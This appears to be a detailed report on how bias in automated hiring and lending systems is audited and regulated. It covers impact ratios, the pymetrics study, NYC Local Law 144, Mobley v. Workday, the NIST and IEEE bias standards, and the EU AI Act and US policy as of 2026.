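The four-fifths rule can miss large differences in rejection rates. If an employer passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the impact ratio is 0.92, above the rule's 0.8 threshold, but the second group's rejection rate is five times the first's.

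A ratio below 0.8 does not prove that an employer broke the law. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EEOC calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer can defend a selection method by showing that it is related to the job and that the business needs it. The dispute may then depend on whether another method would have served the same purpose with less effect on the group selected less often.

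The guidance is also losing official support. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidance's approach to adverse impact conflicts with Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. Federal personnel rules stopped referring to the guidance on 31 July. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a plan to withdraw its guidelines. The National Law Review lists November 2026 as the projected date for a final decision and January 2027 for it to take effect, so employers should check the current position. The calculation is still a useful warning sign whatever its legal status.

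### How pooling hides a disparity

The result of the test depends on which applications the tester counts together. Suppose a vendor's software screens people for two jobs, and 1,000 people from each group apply for each job.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 600 (60%) | 750 (75%) | 0.80 (group A) |
| Second job | 600 (60%) | 420 (42%) | 0.70 (group B) |
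| Both jobs together | 1,200 (60%) | 1,170 (58.5%) | 0.975 (group B) |

For the second job, group B's ratio is 0.70, and with a z of 8 the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The pooled ratio of 0.975 hides this gap. Group B applicants who missed out on the second job are not helped by the success of others in their group in the first.

Pooling applicants across jobs can produce a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose one job accepts 80% of applicants from both groups and another accepts 20% from both. If 80% of group A apply for the first job, 80% of group B apply for the second, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the pooled acceptance rates are 68% for group A and 32% for group B, a ratio of 0.47. An auditor should therefore test each job separately.

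### pymetrics, position by position

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) audits hiring systems using records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for many large employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company supplied the data and could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not block publication.

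Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, trust and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model was therefore trained to detect resemblance to the employer's current staff, not success in the job. Amazon's recruiting tool may have had the same weakness. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation.

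| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Positions with adverse impact, corrected | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
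| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Every group passes comfortably when all the applications are pooled. Tested separately, 82 positions had adverse impact against Black applicants. These were 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data to test, not of all 1,746. They attracted a disproportionate number of applications, so 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, says 26% of Black applicants, but that is the share of applications.)

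If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most recommended group, 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method for the correction in the table, to limit false alarms from testing hundreds of positions. The method keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant gaps to 5% or less. It ranks the results from least to most likely to be due to chance and sets stricter limits for those nearer the top. With 772 tests, the 100th result would have to meet a limit of 100/772 × 0.05, or about 0.0065, instead of the usual 0.05.

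The correction also discards some real disparities. It removed 54 of the 136 positions with apparent adverse impact against Black applicants, and the data don't show which of the 54 were false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in law, because the EEOC can choose to investigate a single employer.

Testing by sex alone would have missed most of the adverse impact. Only 17 positions, or 1.75% of those tested, had adverse impact against women as a whole. Yet 43.8% of applications from Black women and 35.4% of those from Black men went to positions with adverse impact against their group. Both figures are higher than the 25.9% for all Black applicants, partly because the researchers compared more groups, which tends to raise the highest selection rate.

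### Why earlier audits found no problem

Bommasani and colleagues describe two earlier audits, both favourable to pymetrics. In 2021, outside researchers with funding from pymetrics inspected seven of its models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. In 2023, pymetrics' own researchers published selection rates for all applications together, and no group's ratio fell below 0.8.

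Neither audit contradicts the new findings. The 2023 figures were pooled, and Bommasani and colleagues got similar results when they pooled theirs. The 2021 audit covered seven of several hundred models and mainly examined how pymetrics had built them. A model can also meet a limit on its developers' data and then fail when different people apply, much as Amsterdam's repaired welfare model did. That may have happened here, but the researchers could not see enough of the development process to confirm it.

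The new study lacks race data for about 60% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, since they could not count affected people of unknown race or test positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. That expectation is reasonable, but the ratio for a particular position could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race fare differently from those who do not.

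The data also record only the software's recommendations, not employers' final decisions. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, so employers probably rejected most of the people the software did not recommend. The data don't show how well the applicants would have done the work, so an employer might be able to justify some of the gaps. The study uses the American test as a benchmark, but many of the positions may have been outside American law, since only about a third of the applicants who named a country named the United States.

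### One vendor, many employers

If several companies use the same hiring vendor, their judgements of an applicant may have a lot in common. pymetrics stored people's game results and reused them for further applications within 330 days. It also used 42 of its models for more than one employer, so if one of these models rejected an applicant at one company, it would automatically reject them at the next company that used it.

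Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% were not recommended for any of them. Among those who applied to ten, the figure was 4%. By a rough calculation, if each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate, a more careful baseline, and also found that significantly more people were rejected everywhere than chance would produce. The figure for ten applications rests on only about 21 people, 4% of the 522 who applied to exactly ten positions. The figure for four applications is much firmer because about 3,600 people were rejected everywhere.

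In data from the experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies, the researchers found about as many applicants rejected everywhere as would be expected if each company decided independently. They suggest that the excess of such rejections in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to having one vendor assess everyone.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the fictitious résumés were designed to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Ten employers acting independently might all reject the same weak candidate. Without a measure of applicants' ability, the study cannot separate the effect of ability from the effect of sharing a vendor.

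A simulation shows that even the rejected applicants could have been recommended by some models. The researchers ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and at least 52 models recommended each of them. Because people do not apply for every job, the researchers also limited each person to models that had assessed other people with overlapping applications. Under that limit, applicants would need to apply to 25 positions to reduce the risk of rejection everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

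An audit of one employer cannot detect this problem, because finding it requires tracking the same applicant across companies. Usually only the vendor has the records to do that.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* states that an employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if the tool has been audited for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have been notified.

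An independent auditor must conduct the audit and report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a disparity when the employer interviews only the best candidates. In an invented example, half of each of two equal-sized groups score above the median, but 14% of one group and 6% of the other are in the top tenth. The audit would report a ratio of 1.00, but if the employer interviewed only the top tenth, the ratio of the groups' interview rates would be 0.43.

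Few employers have published audits of their hiring systems. Wright and colleagues found 13 audit reports. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and, by early November 2024, had found 44 reports containing 116 separate audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report says more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications.

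The missing audits do not prove that the other 98% broke the law. Some of their software may only store applications. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule people's judgement. An employer that considers the score one factor among several can therefore decide that it need not publish an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether a company without an audit is exempt or ignoring the law.

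### What the published audits show

Most of the difference between the two studies' results could come from whether the researchers counted ratios or whole audits, each of which contains many ratios. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues report that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. If an audit has 14 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, there is a 44% chance that at least one will be.

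The data behind the ratios are a bigger concern. An auditor may combine records from several employers and several kinds of job, which is how the pymetrics disparities disappeared. An employer can also rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that probably contained some of the same results, so a reader of JetBlue's audit could not tell how the software treated JetBlue's own applicants.

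When there are too few real records, auditors may use test data instead, as 16% of the reports did. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, a method that will usually find no bias even if the software is biased.

Of the 116 audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if everyone with missing data belonged to it:

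lowest rate = selected / (applied + missing)

highest rate = (selected + missing) / (applied + missing)

Suppose a tool selects 550 of 1,000 white applicants and 100 of 200 Black applicants, and another 100 applicants have not stated their race. The reported ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 0.50 / 0.55 = 0.91. If those 100 applicants were all Black, the ratio would be 0.61 if the tool rejected them all and 1.21 if it selected them all.

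Under these extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the share would be 28%. The researchers accept that the extreme case is unlikely, but even the milder assumption makes it hard to call a tool fair. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked data on the vast majority of applicants.

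An employer that wants to know whether its hiring is biased needs to ask for more data than the law requires. It needs the counts for its own applicants, for each job, at the cut-off it uses, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown.

### What the state comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

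DCWP had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, some concerning the auditors' independence and the data they had used. All 32 companies had published an audit, so these reviews did not cover companies that should have published one but did not.

Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints and closer checks of audits, with more technical help. However, it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate fully the ones the comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. (Timko and Schmidt work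 for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and carried out all of those with duplicated results.)

Refusals matter more than promises because an employer that gives no notice of its hiring system and publishes no audit of it is the least likely to attract complaints.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that it would not otherwise publish. The most closely watched one in this field is against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that the company's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered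 him.

The first dispute was over whether anyone could sue a software vendor for hiring decisions at other companies. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent by screening applicants for them. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim.

In June 2026 the court refused Workday's latest request to dismiss claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The suit now includes claims of disability discrimination and of violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, although the company is based there. At a hearing the judge called this position "odd" because it seemed to expose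 the company to the laws of every other state and country instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

None of these rulings decides whether the software is biased. Mobley still has to prove that Workday's software, rather than the employers' own staff or rules, caused the rejections, and that it disadvantaged Black, older or disabled applicants.

A long run of rejections is weak evidence that hiring software discriminated against an applicant. If each of 100 jobs independently interviewed 5% of its applicants, a typical applicant would have a 0.6% chance of getting no interviews. If each interviewed 1%, the chance would be 37%. Even an improbable run would not show why the applicant was rejected, since software that consistently marked someone down for a legitimate reason would produce the same pattern.

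Selection rates by group for each job would be much stronger evidence. Workday or its customers may be able to calculate them for race from what applicants have stated. They could often estimate age from graduation dates. Disability will be the hardest to test, because many applicants do not disclose it and disabilities differ so much that software could treat one group of disabled people well and another badly. A New York City audit would not help with age or disability, because the city's law does not require results for them.

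## Managing bias across an organisation, and what the law requires

An audit covers one period, so somebody has to keep checking for bias afterwards. Rotterdam had written code to check its welfare model's scores by group but did not use it, and British officers did not always record their face searches. Bias management, an organisation's continuing process for finding, reducing and tracking bias throughout a system's life, is meant to prevent such lapses. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published as NIST Special Publication 1270, gives voluntary guidance on this process.

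### Three kinds of bias

The NIST guidance sorts bias by where it comes from:

- Systemic bias comes from an institution's ordinary rules and practices, which can put a group at a disadvantage even if nobody is prejudiced. Services designed without disabled people in mind are one example.
- Statistical bias is systematic error, often because the data do not represent the people the system will meet. A model trained on answers to an online questionnaire, for instance, reflects only the people who use that website.
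- Human bias is systematic error in people's thinking. A caseworker may trust a score because a computer produced it, or follow it only when it confirms a stereotype.

One failure can involve all three categories of bias. In the care-management case, unequal access to medicine was systemic, using cost as a label turned it into a measurement error, and doctors did little to correct the scores. The categories are still useful because different people have to act on each one. A data scientist can collect more records, but only managers can change how the organisation treats people. Schwartz and colleagues warn that awareness of a bias does not give people control over it, so training staff to recognise their own biases is not enough.

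Examining only the software can miss the cause of bias. The guidance describes a field test in which an advertiser promoted careers in science and technology to both sexes, but over 20% more men than women saw the advertisement. The software minimised cost, and advertisers pay more to reach women because women make more of the decisions about household purchases. The code would have shown a rule about cost but no mention of sex.

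### Data, testing and people

Schwartz and colleagues identify three areas where organisations struggle. The first is datasets, because teams tend to use whatever data they can get and adapt the question to fit.

The second is testing, which teams often do under ideal conditions before choosing the most accurate model, which may not be the least harmful. They may also fail to check that the system measures what it is supposed to measure. Journalists at the German broadcaster BR24 examined a hiring tool meant to assess personality from video, and found that it gave candidates higher scores if they wore glasses or sat in front of a bookshelf.

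Comparing groups can also miss discrimination against disabled people. An applicant with a hand tremor might fail a timed computer game even if disabled applicants as a whole pass as often as everyone else. The employer may still have broken American disability law by screening out someone who could do the job. The remedy is an individual adjustment, such as a different test.

The third area is human factors. According to the guidance, relying on professionals to catch mistakes in a system's output is "not a viable approach", although organisations often assume that it works. The wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches support the guidance. People also use systems for purposes the developers did not intend. The developers of a tool that helped large American cities allocate housing to homeless people began phasing it out after several cities used it as a full assessment instead of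 a first screening.

The guidance recommends that an organisation monitor results by group after launch and give people a way to report errors and appeal. Written policies should cover testing, sensitive data, audits and what to do when something goes wrong. A named person should be responsible for managing bias, and pay and promotion should reward staff for reducing risk. Large banks often use separate teams to build models, manage their risks and audit them, though a small organisation may not have enough staff for this.

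Schwartz and colleagues based this advice on published research, a workshop, public comments and practice in industries such as banking. They did not test whether it reduces bias, and they say no practice or combination of practices is a cure. The guidance sets no limit on how large a disparity may be, so each organisation has to choose its own.

### One lender, from decision to retirement

The table turns the NIST advice into a sequence of steps for a hypothetical European lender that wants a model to decide personal loan applications. The owners and stopping conditions are invented, and another organisation could choose different ones.

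| Stage | Owner | Record | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | Head of lending | Purpose, alternatives, and error rates of current staff decisions | A simpler change would do the job |
| Label and data | Data manager | Datasheet, and a comparison of the label with other evidence | The label misrepresents a group, or a group is too small to test |
| Training and testing | Tester outside the development team | Counts of right and wrong predictions for each group | A gap exceeds the limit chosen before the test |
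| Trial | Chief risk officer | Scores for new applications, which staff still decide without seeing them | The test results do not hold for new applicants |
| Use | Operations manager | Monthly approvals by group, staff overrides and later repayments | A gap exceeds the limit, or the monthly figures are missing |
| Complaints | Head of customer service | Each complaint, its cause and its outcome | Several complaints share an unexplained cause |
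| Changes to the model | Chief risk officer | What changed, and new test results | Nobody has repeated the tests |
| Retirement | Head of lending | Replacement process, and past decisions to reconsider | Wrongly refused applicants have not had a new decision |

At the last stage, the model is already out of use, so the condition stops the head of lending from closing the project. Missing figures have to count as a reason to suspend the model, because otherwise a manager could keep it running by not collecting them. The lender's auditors should also check once a year that every record exists.

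Monitoring a lender is difficult because the lender never sees how many of the people it refused would have repaid. To find out, this lender makes small loans to a random sample of applicants whom its model would narrowly refuse.

The model refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20%. The lender still offers €1,000 loans to 400 applicants with predicted risks between 20% and 22%, half from the ethnic majority and half from a minority. If the scores mean the same thing in both groups, about 79% of each should repay. Of the 200 borrowers in each group, 156 from the majority (78%) and 178 from the minority (89%) repay. The gap is 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 18. The model has overstated the risk of lending to minority applicants, and some of those it refuses are safer than majority applicants it accepts.

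The lender had decided in advance to suspend automatic refusals if this gap exceeded 5 points and chance could not explain it. Both conditions are met, so the chief risk officer suspends them. The experiment has cost the lender at most €66,000 in unpaid principal from 66 defaults.

The investigation finds all three kinds of bias. Many minority applicants have short credit records because they used to borrow from relatives, which is a systemic bias. The training data contain few such people, which is a statistical bias. Staff were allowed to overrule the model but did so in only 3 of 900 refusals, which suggests that they trusted it too much. The lender starts accepting rent payments as evidence of reliability, collects more records, and has staff judge a sample of applications before they see the score. It then repeats the tests. If the gap remains, the lender retires the model and invites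 new applications from the people it may have wrongly refused.

Complaints alone would probably not have revealed this, because a refused applicant can point out a wrong income figure but cannot know how often people with the same score repay.

### What the standards require

Several standards describe a similar process. The engineering association IEEE (2024) publishes one of them, IEEE 7003-2024, as a free download. It covers how to choose test data, define and communicate the uses developers have tested a system for, and keep users from misreading the system's output. The standard centres on a "bias profile", a document in which the organisation records its decisions about bias. IEEE separates harmful bias from "productive" bias, which an organisation introduces deliberately, so the profile should explain any difference the organisation intends.

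The international specification ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers a system from conception to disposal. The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), addresses the people affected by the system, purchasing, data sources, acceptance criteria, testing and monitoring. It applies to models that sort cases or predict numbers, such as the lender's, but not to a chatbot's open-ended answers. The European standards bodies approved it provisionally for three years. *Standardised bias?* stresses that it is a technical specification, not a full standard.

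A full European standard, prEN 18283, is still a draft. *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN, dates the English draft to November 2026. The standard is meant to set requirements for assessing and treating bias in both data and models. Its scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", which seems to leave companies considerable freedom to decide which biases count.

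| Document | Status in late 2026 | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 1270 | Voluntary guidance | Whether an organisation has the recommended policies and records |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Published standard | Whether the bias profile exists and matches what the organisation did |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Provisional specification in Europe | Whether the organisation set acceptance criteria and tested against them |
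| prEN 18283 | Draft | Nothing final yet |

An auditor can check a process more easily than a result. The NIST guidance, for example, lets each organisation decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable, so a lender following it could set a limit of 30 points, meet it and have every record in order. A buyer should therefore ask for the limit and the counts as well as any certificate.

The European standard will matter more if the EU cites it in its Official Journal, because companies that follow a cited standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. None of the bias documents has been cited. Voting on a related standard for quality management closed in June 2026, but CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) still lists it as "Not Harmonized".

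To save time, the European standards bodies have allowed some AI standards to skip the final vote if an earlier consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says comments from the consultation would then be addressed in the next version. If the bias standard takes this route, companies may have to work with a first version that still has known faults.

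### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Article 10 requires the company that develops such a system to examine its data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The company must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups.

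Developers of most systems in these fields will assess their own compliance. Of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, can currently involve an outside assessor. Equality bodies will be able to check a company's claims by obtaining its documents through the authority that supervises it.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act from 27 July 2026, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready:

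| System | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities already in use when the duties begin | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Private companies have a larger exemption than public authorities. If a lender puts a credit model into use in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk duties will not apply to it. A welfare office with an equally old system would have until August 2030 to comply. Other European law still applies. The Dutch regulator fined the tax authority under data-protection law for its use of nationality, and EU equality law already prohibits many neutral-looking practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason.

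The 2026 amendment also makes it easier to test for bias. European data-protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The Act originally let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI. Testing for bias by sex or age does not depend on this permission, because neither is a special category.

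Article 4a requires all of the following:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
2. The organisation limits reuse of the data and applies strong security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
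6. Its records explain why it needed the data.

The invented lender could use this permission to ask applicants about their ethnic origin and compare repayments. The fourth condition makes an independent audit difficult, because an outside auditor may not be allowed to see individual records. The fifth makes long-term monitoring awkward, because the lender may have to ask new applicants for the same information after each correction. The lender could keep the counts for each group if they do not identify anyone.

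Europe's data-protection authorities had accepted the idea of a wider permission but, according to the National Law Review, wanted it limited to what was strictly necessary. The final text includes that limit. It also states that Article 4a does not oblige organisations outside the original permission to look for bias.

### The federal retreat in the United States

American discrimination law covers both intentional disparate treatment and the disparate impact of neutral-looking practices, as the Apple Card inquiry illustrated. Disparate impact matters more for machine learning, because developers usually leave race and sex out of their models, but their software can still produce disparities nobody intended.

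In 2024, US federal agencies promised to apply existing law to automated systems. The Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) names unrepresentative data, opaque models and flawed assumptions about users as possible sources of unlawful discrimination. It also cites EEOC advice on how hiring software could lead to disparate impact.

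The Trump administration changed course in April 2025 with Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive its funding. The planned withdrawal of the EEOC's hiring guidelines is part of the same change in policy. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its equal-credit rules, so lenders should check the current text.

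In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main law against job discrimination. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue employers on that ground. Intentional discrimination also remains illegal. But a private lawsuit is expensive, and a rejected applicant rarely has data on how other applicants fared.

Supporters of the retreat argue that the threat of liability pushes employers to manage outcomes by race. This happened in New Haven, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because it feared a lawsuit over their racial impact. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that doing so was itself unlawful discrimination. Supporters add that groups can differ for reasons an employer did not cause, and that the legal test is unclear. Schwartz and colleagues note that federal appeals courts disagree on whether a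 gap must be large as well as statistically significant.

Opponents reply that showing a disparity is only the first step in a case, because an employer can still justify the method that caused it. They also argue that a test of intent would miss most software failures. The care-management product did not use race, and there is no evidence that its makers meant to harm Black patients. Those patients would probably have had no case under a rule that covered only intentional discrimination. Such a rule would also give companies less reason to test for disparities, because a bad result would be evidence against them and not testing would carry little risk.

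The concern about racial balancing is reasonable when the remedy is a separate threshold for each race. It is much weaker when a developer can improve the decision itself by replacing a bad label or a misleading input, as in the care-management software. Clearer rules on how large a gap must be to support a claim, and on what counts as a good defence, would answer much of the criticism without ending liability.

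### State laws that remain

States can still prohibit unintended discrimination under their own laws:

- Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, or from using postcodes as a proxy for them. Employers must also tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring.
- California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years. Whether an employer tested for bias, and how well, can count in a discrimination case.
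- New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 that set out how disparate-impact claims work under state law, including claims about automated tools.

New York City's audit law also remains, despite its weak enforcement.

Massachusetts has applied its general consumer and lending law to a credit model. In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the state's allegations. One was that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement shows that a lender can face a claim over an unintended proxy even without an AI-specific law, though it is not a court finding.

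Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state postponed its start from February to June 2026, so companies there should check its current form. A federal order of December 2025 said the law might force models to produce false results, and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. That criticism would be fair if a law required equal outcomes regardless of accuracy, but a duty of reasonable care does not require that.

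### Whether bias management reduces failures

Most evidence on practice comes from what organisations say and what their staff report. In *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025) analysed 65 industry reports, blog posts and other non-academic texts. These texts describe fairness work at several stages of development, including data handling, training and monitoring, but a company's guide to monitoring doesn't show that the company monitors its own systems. Nguyen and colleagues also reviewed earlier research and concluded that most industry efforts rely on informal practices such as checklists and team discussions, and that teams often treat fairness as an afterthought.

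For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on responsible AI in the technology industry. Many struggled to get attention for ethical problems when their companies rewarded product launches and measurable results. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they depended on, and raising a problem could put their own careers at risk. So few interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but they suggest that making someone responsible for bias will achieve little unless that person can delay a launch.

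There seems to be no study showing that organisations with a bias-management programme, or a certificate for one of these standards, have fewer failures than similar organisations without one. Counting reported failures would not be a fair comparison, because an organisation that looks harder will find more. A better study would have outsiders run the same tests on products from both kinds of organisation, before and after the programmes began, and compare how much the gaps between demographic groups had changed.
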